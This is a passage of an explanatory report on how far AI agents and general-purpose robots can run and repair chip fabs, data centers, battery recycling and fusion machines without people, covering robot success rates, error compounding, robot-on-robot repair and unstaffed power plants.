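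There is good evidence that fabs depend on such knowledge. Wes Smith of Galaxy Semiconductor told Semiconductor Engineering that service intervals rest partly on "educated guessing from the experienced maintenance teams". McKinsey also reports that losing experienced staff has weakened older fabs. Those fabs kept running, but they lost only some of their experts, which is very different from losing everyone. The "decades" are a guess, and Lee admits not knowing the industry well enough to have a strong view.

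Cotra first replies that companies will train AI on the work itself because automating it is profitable. Lee doubts that a fab would run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, since demand for AI chips is outgrowing supply. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable but suspects that the main obstacle is moving expertise from Taiwan to places such as the United States. If Lee is right, Cotra's point about incentives is stronger, because a system that captured the expertise would be worth even more.

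It is less certain that the necessary training data exists. Fabs record vast numbers of sensor readings, but a work order may list the part a technician replaced without explaining why the technician suspected it.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give some support to Cotra's view. Access to the machines' data improved the agents' scores on average, raising Astra's from 29.5 to 44.2, while toolkits of expert knowledge did not. A written plan of about 500 words then gave a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, nearly half of Astra's advantage. AI can therefore rediscover some useful knowledge from data and write it down briefly. But the agents had labeled data from similar machines, which would not exist for a new type of machine, and they only had to predict a machine's condition, not repair the machine.

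Cotra's other reply is that sufficiently intelligent systems could work out unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes. The evidence for this is good where experiments are easy to run, as they were for Astra, and limited where they are physical. If a fault has ten equally likely causes and testing each means opening a chamber for 12 hours, finding the right one takes 66 hours on average. A fab with 100 similar chambers could apply what it learned from each one to the others, so learning about a common fault would soon take less time. A fault that appears once a year in a single machine offers far fewer chances to learn.

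## What general-purpose robots can do, and how reliably

After a technician or an AI agent finds a fault, repairing it still requires physical work. Factories have millions of robot arms, but most can only repeat stored movements. Developers of general-purpose robots want one machine to learn many tasks, such as packing boxes, folding towels and plugging in cables. Some of these robots are humanoid, while others are a pair of arms on a table or cart.

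### How a robot learns a task

Many of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. One such model is π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it uses Google's open language model Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, to process the images and instructions, and a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, to generate the movements. The language model already connects words with images, so nobody has to teach the robot from scratch what a towel looks like.

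While the robot works, a computer feeds the model the latest camera images, the joint positions and the instruction. The model outputs a short sequence of movements, often about a second long. The robot carries out some or all of it, and the computer runs the model again with new images. Longer sequences leave more time for computing but delay corrections. If a towel slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm may keep moving as if it still held the towel until the next sequence starts.

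Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that runs the company's models in the cloud for other firms' robots. Some early users had network connection problems, which are another thing that can stop an unattended machine.

Training begins with a large mix of data, which may include recordings from many robots, images, text and videos of people. Operators then demonstrate a particular task by teleoperation while a computer records the images and movements. In imitation learning, the training program adjusts the model until its movements closely match the operators'. Because operators mostly show the task going well, a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration included, and its next movement is then likely to be worse.

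In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the successful movements more likely. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a reinforcement learning method that helped its robots succeed more often and work faster on real tasks.

To adapt a model to a new job, companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. They repeat these steps several times. One user, Almond, needed four days of this before its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself.

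Teleoperation produces at most one hour of data for each hour an operator works, so some companies also record people doing ordinary work. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, adds about 35 minutes of such recordings every second, the equivalent of recording 2,100 people at once. Simulation is another cheap source of data, especially for balance and walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer that the company trained entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments.

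### The strongest results of 2026

The best robots now rarely fail at tasks they have been trained on. In April 2026 Generalist released GEN-1, which averaged a 99% success rate on six tasks, according to The Robot Report. Its predecessor averaged 64%, and models trained only on these tasks averaged 19%. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, serviced robot vacuum cleaners over 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times.

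If every attempt in these runs succeeded, the runs provide very different amounts of evidence about reliability. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 86 shirts without a failure 42% of the time, so the true rate in that run could be 99% or even somewhat lower. The same robot would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some complex tasks did not reach 99%, especially at a useful speed.

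A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. About five napkins came out wrong, but none stopped the work. This is the longest autonomous run in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI. DYNA's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months.

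Some robots can now handle cables, which have long been among the hardest parts to automate. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to push connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. In a laboratory test with rigid connectors, a robot succeeded every time but took 27 seconds per insertion. In both cases the socket was easy to reach. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to wire the inside of a PC case, which is closer to the work of repairing the inside of a machine.

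Robotic hands with five fingers are still much less reliable than simple grippers. Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026. By the company's own figures, discussed in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the model scored 89.6% on precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40% on a task with a ziplock bag and a humanlike hand. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the version released that November as DeepMind's most capable, with better dexterity and reliability.

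Robots succeed less often when the task or the surroundings are new. In *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), a model completed 80.8% of the simple household tasks it had trained on in simulation, 60.0% of familiar tasks that combine several skills, and 30.6% of unfamiliar combinations.

In one of the largest tests in unfamiliar places, Figure rented 30 homes near San Francisco and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels without collecting any data there first. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person made any trial a failure. The robots had trained for these three chores in other places, so the test measured how well known skills transfer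 to new homes and objects, not whether a robot can work out a new chore.

Learning a new task from almost no data is harder still. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a language model proposes actions and a second model, called a world model, predicts how the scene would look after each one. The paper reports success rates of 60% and 70% on two new tasks with a real robot, after only ten exploratory attempts, all of which failed. The conventional robot models scored zero, even after training on the same ten attempts. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) described a general AI model that built a simulation of a pedal bin and practiced in it. The model then controlled a four-legged robot that had to step on the pedal and throw away cans.

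| Test | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, six tasks | Trained on these tasks | 99% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| World Dreamer v5-lite, four tasks | Real robots, trained on these tasks | 78.8% |
| Figure's humanoids, three chores | Trained chores, unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, five-fingered hand | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| World Dreamer v5-lite, combined tasks | Simulation, unfamiliar combinations | 30.6% |

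Developers ran most of these tests on their own systems, and the rows are not comparable. Even the same model's scores vary widely between tests. The older model π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025 as able to clean homes it had never seen, scored 65.0% on World Dreamer's four real tasks and 36.4% on seven others in *LM-X* (2026). It scored 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *LM-X* gives each model 20 trials per task, and 15 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

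Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, although Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows goods in warehouses, comes close to human speed. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person does in five hours. That may be acceptable for folding laundry, but on an assembly line with a fixed pace, four such robots would have to share each worker's job.

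### How errors add up over a long job

A repair or an assembly can take dozens of steps. If a robot gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. A 50-step job succeeds about 61% of the time at 99% per step and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. To finish 99% of such jobs, the robot would have to get 99.98% of its steps right.

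Many errors don't ruin the job, because the robot can pick up what it dropped and try again. If it recovers from a share r of its errors, the chance of finishing becomes:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Success per step | 50 steps, no recovery | 50 steps, 90% of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 78% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Recovering from nine errors in ten helps as much as making every step ten times more reliable, and it may be easier to achieve. But a robot cannot undo some errors, such as dropping a brittle quartz ring on the floor. If one error in ten does permanent damage, better recovery alone cannot improve results beyond those in the right-hand column. A retry can also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, such as when a camera cannot make out a transparent bag.

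The robot also has to notice the error. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that checks live video for slips, spills and misalignments during a task. The previous version used still images. The new model should catch a dropped screw, but a twisted O-ring under a closed lid would stay hidden until the leak test.

Published success rates usually count whole tasks, so they already include attempts in which the robot made a mistake and recovered. If Figure's robots completed 56% of the tidying trials, the same as their overall rate, they successfully put away each of about 14 toys roughly 96% of the time.

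A success rate also determines how many people a group of robots needs. Suppose each job takes five minutes and a person spends three minutes on every failure. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every 8.3 hours, so it has a 38% chance of getting through an eight-hour night without help. It needs about 22 seconds of human time per hour, so one person could in principle look after more than 100 of them. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time would need 16 minutes of human time per hour, so one person could look after three.

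At least one company that packs orders with robots has people who step in remotely when needed. Physical Intelligence, which supplies the robots' models, quotes the company on its partners page as reporting "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". A robot doing five-minute jobs would need to succeed 99.97% of the time to match the 250 hours between failures in the specification for a chipmaking tool.

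### Humanoids in factories

BMW has one of the longest records with humanoids. At its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot worked for about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That is about one car every two and a half minutes, but 1,250 hours is only 52 days of continuous operation. The electronics in the forearm and wrist caused enough trouble that Figure redesigned them for its next robot, the Figure 03. Figure has since deployed 40 of these at the plant, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding its tests there and in Leipzig.

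The robots in Spartanburg now move components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026, Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, told the New York Times that "they're still slower than humans", though he stressed that development was fast. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, which quotes the interview, describes similar work at other carmakers, where robots also bring the parts and people still fit them. Mercedes is testing Apptronik humanoids for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai intends to use robots from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics to organize parts for assembly workers.

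BMW also uses Aeon, a humanoid on wheels from Hexagon. One of its jobs is carrying a spoiler about a hundred feet from one line to another. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Hexagon's robotics president, Arnaud Robert, discusses Hexagon's plan with the parts maker Schaeffler, which could eventually put up to 1,000 of these robots to work. Hexagon cares most about the time per cycle and the amount of human intervention. Robert expects humans and robots to work together in the factory of the future and does not expect it to be lights-out.

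The Chinese company UBTECH opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou in September 2026, with a planned capacity of over 10,000 robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes how UBTECH's own wheeled robots unload pallets, pick parts and refill bins there. The line is meant to finish one robot every ten minutes. At that pace, it would build 10,000 robots in about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single shifts. So far, UBTECH has confirmed the pace only in simulation and in a very recent start-up, and it has not named a customer for the plant's output.

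Tesla has even larger plans for its humanoid, Optimus. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that "early production" has started in Fremont, on a line with a capacity of a million robots a year. Elon Musk expects it to take a year or more to reach this rate, and customer shipments should begin in 2027.

Capacity, sales and useful work are easy to confuse, so the table separates them.

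| Maker | Production | Robots with customers | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Early production; line for 1 million a year | None yet; shipments planned for 2027 | No customer work yet |
| UBTECH | New plant for over 10,000 a year | No named customer for this plant | Parts handling in its own plant |
| Figure | Total unclear | 40 at BMW | Moving parts, more slowly than people |
| Hexagon | Total unclear | Some at BMW; up to 1,000 planned at Schaeffler | Moving spoilers and other parts |
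| Robot.com | Total unclear | Nearly 40 at about a dozen firms | Packing and organizing |

The figures for Robot.com, which makes a wheeled humanoid, come from 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). Cotra's rough estimate for the whole world is 10,000 humanoids a year. Far fewer do paid work at a pace that a factory would accept from a person, and it is unclear how many of those work without remote help. Even the software companies earn little so far. Investors may value Physical Intelligence at $20 billion before it has any revenue (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

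Price is no longer the main obstacle for the cheaper models. Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 (or $500 a month) and Figure's robot at $130,000. If a robot works 5,000 hours a year for three years, the purchase price comes to $0.90 an hour for the G1 and $8.67 for Figure's. A robot working at a quarter of human speed needs four hours to do an hour's worth of human work, which would cost $3.60 with the G1 and about $35 with Figure's, before electricity, repairs and human help. Repairs could easily be the largest cost, since a $1,000 repair every 100 hours would add $10 to each hour of running time, or $40 to each hour's worth of human work.

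### Is the body or the software holding robots back?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not yet very useful. Lee thinks the bodies are far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying, however good its software.

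According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument about touch, that engineers lack sensors to record the signals people rely on when they use their hands. If he is right, more demonstrations would not help much, because they would leave out the most important data. Collier also gives a common reply, that robots can make up for this with other sensors, as self-driving cars do with radar and laser scanners. Figure has taken a step in this direction by putting cameras in its robots' palms and touch sensors in their fingertips.

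Cotra leans toward thinking that software is a bigger obstacle than hardware. If software could use today's robot bodies well, the thousands of humanoids that companies already build each year would be much more valuable.

Teleoperation can test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands, the body is good enough, and the problem is in the software when the robot fails alone. Operators have managed this, at least some of the time, for every task that a robot has learned from teleoperated demonstrations. If a robot cannot seat an O-ring alone and operators cannot do it through the robot either, better software may not be enough.

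The results of 2026 mostly support Cotra on success rates. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of the trials in unfamiliar homes when the company included recordings of people and 9% when it left them out, with the same hardware. GEN-1's rise from 64% to 99% also came from a better model. Physical Intelligence has trained a robot to turn a key in a lock, which one roboticist had called "crazy hard", "especially without any force sensing". The robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company's robots succeeded only about half the time over the whole set of such challenges.

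DeepMind's 40% with the five-fingered hand is harder to interpret. The hand may lack the necessary touch and strength, or the model may not yet control so many joints well. The model's high score with the gripper doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was on a different task.

Lee has the better case on durability, which matters most for running without people. A few hundred trials are too few to show that a gear will wear out after 3,000 hours. Running a fleet only partly solves this. Forty robots accumulate 5,000 hours in just over five days, which is enough to expose frequent random faults, but each robot has run for at most 125 hours, too short a time to expose slow wear. Hardware faults also take longer to fix than software faults, because a weak wrist has to be redesigned, built, fitted and worn in again, whereas a software update can reach the whole fleet at once. Batteries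 are another limit, as even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain.

Lee and Cotra both accept that the two obstacles interact. Lee thinks cheap, durable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs, which is the idea behind robot-ready equipment. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and would track the quality of hands and the number of humanoids over time.

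### Special-purpose machines

A factory can also avoid the problem by not using humanoids. Rivière and Denain find that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. Le Fil Robotique points out that a fixed arm doesn't need to balance or understand the factory, and is usually faster, more reliable and easier to maintain. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing arms with hands but no legs, and Hexagon chose wheels. Dextro, the robot that services etch chambers, is an ordinary arm on a cart.

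Lee expects this to keep people in factories for a long time. If a simple machine can do 90% of a job and a worker can do the rest by setting a box of parts beside it, the owner has little reason to buy a humanoid robot. Cotra agrees that people automated the easier tasks with specialized machines, but thinks the remaining work requires general-purpose robots because it is varied and includes surprises.

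The strongest economic argument for general-purpose robots is that many jobs are done too rarely to justify a dedicated machine. A $100,000 machine that does one 20-minute job a day for five years costs about $55 per job, while a worker paid $40 an hour does it for about $13. A robot at the same price that could do 20 different jobs of that length each day would cost less than $3 per job. It would have to work nearly seven hours a day, switch between jobs without a technician, and fail rarely enough that repairs and human help cost less than it saved.

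## Repairing machines and buildings by robot

Most repair jobs are rarely repeated. How hard a repair is for a robot depends largely on how much the robot's developers can know about the job in advance. An inspection robot needs little more than a route, while a robot that replaces a bearing in an old pump may encounter a rusted bolt that nobody expected.

The table orders repair work from easiest to hardest. A dash marks a stage without a clear example.

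| Task | In routine use | In trials | Shown in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Robot dogs patrolling data centers | Inspection rounds in a chip fab | — |
| Clean | Chamber walls in some fabs, with an operator | — | Fiber-optic connectors |
| Swap a module made for swapping | Wall tiles in a fusion machine, by teleoperation; edge rings in newer etch tools | Hard drives in data centers; 48-tonne plugs for a fusion machine | Network transceivers |
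| Replace a part in a machine not made for it | A few wear parts in etch chambers, with an operator | — | Unscrewing the cover of a car battery |
| Take apart a corroded or damaged machine | — | Removing used parts from a retired fusion machine, by teleoperation | Only an easier task: taking apart battery packs in good condition |
| Improvise a repair without the right part | — | — | Only a much easier task: working out how to use a pedal bin |

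Apart from the patrols and the edge rings, every routine entry has a person at the controls.

Repair gets much harder when the robot has to do more than swap modules. The designer of a module has already anticipated what will fail and decided where the robot will grip it and how it will come out. In a damaged machine, none of this is certain. To improvise a replacement, the robot also has to know what the missing part was for. A mechanic without the right gasket may cut one from a sheet of rubber, but has to judge whether the rubber will survive the oil and the heat. An AI system might give good advice on the rubber, but a robot would still have to cut and fit a part it had never handled.

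### Fusion machines

The best evidence that people can stay out of a machine for decades comes from JET, the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire that ran until December 2023. *Upgrades make JET’s Remote Handling capabilities one of the most advanced*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which operates the site, reports that staff have been unable to enter the reactor vessel for over 30 years. After one set of experiments in the 1990s, the radiation inside would have given a worker 20 millisieverts, a common annual limit, in less than five hours.

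JET's designers planned for remote maintenance from the start. Owen and Skilton's *Remote Handling at JET* describes two long, jointed booms that reach into the vessel through ports in its side. One carries MASCOT, a two-armed robot, and the other brings tools and parts from an area where people load them. An operator controls MASCOT by moving a matching pair of arms in the control room. Each of MASCOT's motors pushes in proportion to how far its joint lags behind the matching joint in the control room, and the corresponding motor there pushes back, so the operator can feel a bolt tighten.

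The crew must be able to remove a boom from the vessel after any failure. Most joints therefore have two motors, either of which can move the joint alone. Together, the motors can overpower a jammed brake. If everything else fails, special actuators disconnect the drives so that the crew can drag the boom out. Delicate electronics stay outside the vessel, away from the radiation, so about 1,000 wires run through each boom.

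This approach has handled at least one job its designers had not foreseen. In 1998 the operators replaced JET's divertor, the structure at the bottom of the vessel that collects exhaust gas and impurities. They removed 144 modules and installed 192 of a different shape, with few changes to the remote-handling equipment. By the teleoperation test in the previous section, robot bodies are therefore already good enough for a wide range of repairs, at least in a machine designed for robotic repair.

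The robots still need a lot of human work, however. The control room needs at least four operators and usually has six, so an hour of work in the vessel takes about six hours of human work, plus planning. Each type of tile or component needs its own special tool, and there are over 900 tools in total, according to Innovation News Network's *Scientists reunite robots integral to maintaining a fusion energy machine*. UKAEA spent more than 400,000 hours on its latest upgrade of the system, including research and training, or about 200 years of full-time work. The operators will eventually remove over 4,000 tiles and components from the retired reactor. If the upgrade served only that job, it would come to about 100 hours of preparation for each part.

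Around 2017, JET's systems could make some movements automatically, but operators closely directed every operation, and no repairs would have been done without them.

ITER, the much larger fusion reactor under construction in France, will also depend on remote handling. Fusion for Energy's *Europe’s first remote handling tool is in ITER* describes a machine that slides plugs weighing up to 48 tonnes into the reactor's ports with millimeter accuracy. Enlit World's *Ansaldo Nucleare delivers system for ITER fusion project* (2026) reports that Ansaldo Nucleare, the Italian company responsible for the machine, announced in May 2026 that it was complete. The machine passed its tests with a dummy load and will help assemble the reactor. The nuclear-grade versions for maintenance have yet to be built.

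Another set of robots will replace ITER's 54 divertor cassettes, which weigh 10 tonnes each. Engineers have been developing the technology since 2008 using a full-scale mock-up in Finland, according to Fusion for Energy's *F4E and VTT advance remote handling solutions for ITER*. ITER shows how much preparation remote repair takes, but it has no record of actual repairs yet.

### Data centers

Data centers look much easier for repair robots, with their flat floors, standard racks and thousands of copies of the same parts. They also have a strong reason to speed up repairs, because one failed network link can idle a large part of an AI cluster and a spare for every link would cost too much.

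Even so, technicians still did most of the repairs by hand in 2024, according to *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2024). Software detects a fault and issues a ticket, and a technician usually deals with it within days, or hours if it is urgent.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 links and each fails once in five years, so between five and six fail each day. If a repair takes two days, about 11 links are down at any moment. If a robot could do the repair in ten minutes, there would usually be no links down.

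To fix a faulty link, the technician first unplugs the transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light, and plugs it back in after a few seconds. This works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber. If that fails, the technician replaces the transceiver or the cable, and then, if necessary, the network card or switch.

Microsoft's prototypes cover the early steps. One robot moves between the cables, gently pushes them apart and pulls out the transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from its fiber, inspects both, cleans them and puts them back together. It inspects eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If the parts still look dirty, the robot requests human help. The 2024 prototypes did not lay new cables, although Microsoft Research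 now includes fiber installation among its robots' tasks.

Gentle handling matters because technicians who move cables can disturb neighboring links and cause new faults. A robot could report which cables it was about to touch, so software could move traffic off them first. It could also use quiet hours to reseat transceivers before they fail, work that data centers now mostly skip because of the labor and risk.

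Public reports from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about other jobs:

- **Patrols.** Four-legged robots guard some of the largest US data centers, according to Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece are now guarding*. A patrol may spot a problem, but somebody else has to fix it.
- **Used hardware.** Amazon Web Services has machines that process old equipment and extend its useful life by one to two years, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026).
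- **New racks.** SoftBank announced a server rack without cables in September 2025, so that robots can install servers and swap faulty ones. Robotics and Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers* describes the design but gives no results from use.

Google has also tested robots on hard drives, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. This work is closer to repair, but a test doesn't show how many drives robots replace in normal operation.

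Hong and colleagues rate data-center automation from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where robots do every repair unsupervised. At level 2, robots do specialized tasks under supervision or by teleoperation, and at level 3 they complete whole tasks with little supervision. The team was working mainly on levels 1 and 2, and expects the later levels to be easier once it reaches level 2. This seems optimistic, because reseating a transceiver is a common task that rarely varies, while level 4 includes threading new cables through crowded trays and repairing even the faults that occur only once a year.

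### Taking batteries apart

Many repairs begin with taking something apart, which battery recyclers need to do in large volumes. In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on the top cover of a Hyundai Ioniq 5 car battery, which has about 70 fasteners. They compared three methods, with one attempt per fastener.

| Method | Success | Time | Fasteners left, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
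| A person teaches the robot every position | 97% | 24 minutes | 2 |
| A camera locates the fasteners beforehand | 57% | 29 minutes | 30 |
| The camera also guides the tool at each fastener | 83% | 36 minutes | 12 |

The second look is worth the seven extra minutes because it lets the robot remove about 18 more fasteners. But a single remaining screw can hold the cover in place. If failures are independent, even the taught robot has only a 12% chance of removing all 70 fasteners on the first attempt, so it would need a way to detect the ones it missed and try again.

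Disassembling the whole pack by hand took 130 minutes of labor, 98 of them on fasteners. A robot that removed every fastener would still leave people 32 minutes of work on covers, wiring and heavy modules.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly*, tested a two-armed robot on a much smaller pack with 21 cylindrical cells. The robot picked up the pack, removed the lid, tipped out the contents and extracted every cell in 8 of 10 trials, taking 6.0 minutes on average. One trial failed because the holder hid some cells, and the other because a cell slipped. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

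A person also had to remove a thin bracket that the grippers could not hold. This took 5 to 10 seconds, and the researchers did not count it as a failure. It is a minor chore for a recycling company, but the robot took apart none of the ten packs on its own by the removal test.

Neither experiment shows that robots can dismantle damaged machines. The small pack was a dummy with a snap-on lid and no electrical charge, and the team reassembled it after every trial. The Hyundai battery was real, but the researchers had discharged it, and they chose it partly because it can be taken apart and reassembled. A crushed pack may have bent screws and cells that catch fire. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite a review of 63 publications that found human-robot collaboration the most practical approach, because pack designs vary so much and charged cells are dangerous.

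### Redesign the machine or improve the robot?

Owners can make equipment easier for robots to repair or buy robots that can repair existing equipment. Chip plants have the same choice with their process tools.

Redesign works best in new plants, where the manufacturer can spread the cost over many identical units. The necessary change can be small, as with data-center transceivers. Their electrical contacts and latches follow standards, but the end that people grasp varies in shape, material and stiffness, and a large cloud company may use tens of designs. A standard handle would make them much easier for robots to grip without changing how they work. Hong and colleagues add that a hall with no technicians could be denser and use less energy, since it would not need room for people. The risk is that nobody could then walk in to deal with a broken robot.

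How soon a redesign helps depends on how often the owner replaces equipment. A data center that replaces its servers every five years could have only robot-ready servers five years after adopting a new rack. A factory that replaces its machines at an even rate over 20 years would still have half of its old ones after ten. Extending the life of used servers, as Amazon does, saves money but slows the change.

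More capable robots have the advantage in old plants because one robot may be able to work on machines from many manufacturers. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) splits the job of fitting one part into another into two stages. First, a model that processes images and text finds the right place, such as a USB port, and the robot moves close to it. A second program, trained through practice on a real robot with human help, then makes small corrections using cameras and force sensors. On six tasks, the method kept a high success rate when the surroundings looked different, while rival methods almost always failed.

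This is useful progress for factories, where lighting and clutter vary. But lighting doesn't change the force needed to insert a plug. A corroded socket may look normal yet resist the plug in a way the robot has never encountered.

Many old plants could use a cheaper compromise. A plant with 200 identical pumps, for example, could record the positions of their bolts once and add standard lifting points at each pump's next overhaul. In the Hyundai battery experiment, teaching the robot where parts were raised success from 83% to 97% and saved 12 minutes.

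Buildings offer fewer such shortcuts. Their pipes and cables run behind walls, their plans may be out of date, and most will stand for decades. RoboticsTomorrow reports that a robot worked on ten phases of data-center construction, but it was drilling holes in new floors. To repair a leak in a 40-year-old wall, a robot has to find the pipe, open the wall without cutting a cable, and join a new piece to whatever pipe is there.

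### Who repairs the repair robots?

Repair robots also break, and Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data-center technicians into robot technicians. To take over that work too, robots have to spend some of their time repairing each other.

Suppose each robot needs R hours of a robot's labor for every H hours it works. The share of the fleet's working time that goes to its own upkeep is then R/H, and the share left for other work is 1 − R/H. A robot that is being repaired cannot work either. If it is out of action only while another robot repairs it, the share of all hours that the fleet spends on useful work is:

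(H − R) / (H + R)

Suppose a robot needs 2 hours of repair by a human technician for every 100 hours it works. A robot doing the same repairs at a quarter of human speed would need 8 hours. If one repair in five fails and has to start again, the average rises to 10 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, about 91 would be under repair at any moment, another 91 would be repairing them, and 818 would be free for other work.

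| Repair hours per 100 hours of work (R) | Working time spent on upkeep | Useful share of all hours | Robots needed for the output of 100 that never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 96% | 104 |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 122 |
| 50 | 50% | 33% | 300 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

In terms of labor, the fleet sustains itself whenever R is less than H. Even slow robots that often fail could meet this condition. For the fleet to be useful as well, R must be well below H.

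It is much harder for robots to make every kind of repair. Suppose each robot in the example breaks down once per 100 hours of work, and the robots can fix 95% of the breakdowns. If the fleet runs around the clock, it has about 80,000 breakdowns a year, and roughly 4,000 of them need a person. At two hours each, that is work for four full-time technicians, compared with 80 if people did all the repairs. But without those four, each robot works for only 2,000 hours on average before it has a fault that no robot can fix, and half the fleet is out of service after about nine weeks. If the robots could fix 99.9% of breakdowns, losing half the fleet would take almost nine years. Reusing parts from broken robots would help for a while, but the fleet would eventually need new parts and new robots.

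Small fleets also risk having all their robots broken at once. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers four repair robots that are each available 95% of the time. If they fail independently and any two are enough for critical repairs, the fleet can make those repairs 99.95% of the time. The paper calls this figure optimistic, since a fault in shared software, power or rails can disable several robots together.

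The formula also assumes that each robot stays 95% available however many others are down, so something must always be able to repair it. If robots do all the repairs and each repair takes two of them, a third robot failing while two are still down leaves too few to repair any of them. The remaining 0.05% would then be a risk of losing the whole fleet, rather than about four hours of downtime a year.

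The paper therefore proposes several layers of rescue. Rails, winches and towing points would work without local power. Fixed arms and mobile robots could repair each other, with a complete spare kept switched off. If the whole local set failed, a visiting machine could replace it, and people would step in only after that. Plans for DEMO, the proposed fusion power plant that would follow ITER, include similar precautions. *DEMO Hot Cell and Ex-Vessel Remote Handling* (2013) calls for backup systems that let equipment return itself to the maintenance area, because people might be unable to enter. Yet *Maintenance Duration Estimate for a DEMO Fusion Power Plant* (2014) assumes skilled operators, tested procedures and enough spare parts for every likely failure.

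## Keeping the power on

Robots can repair one another only as long as they can recharge, so everything in the previous sections depends on electricity. Electricity is well suited to unattended production in one respect, because it leaves the plant through a wire and nobody has to pack it or clear it off the floor. Many hydroelectric stations, gas plants, substations, and wind and solar farms run with no one on site.

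Running such a plant means starting and stopping machines, adjusting their output and responding to alarms. Software does much of this, and operators can do most of the rest from a control room hundreds of kilometers away. Maintenance still requires a crew on site. Crews may visit an unstaffed plant dozens of times a year, and how long it would last without them depends on how much it needs those visits.

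The table gives typical figures for large modern plants. They are approximate, partly because owners count contractors differently.

| Plant | People | Planned stops |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear reactor | 500 to 800 permanent staff | About a month every 18 to 24 months |
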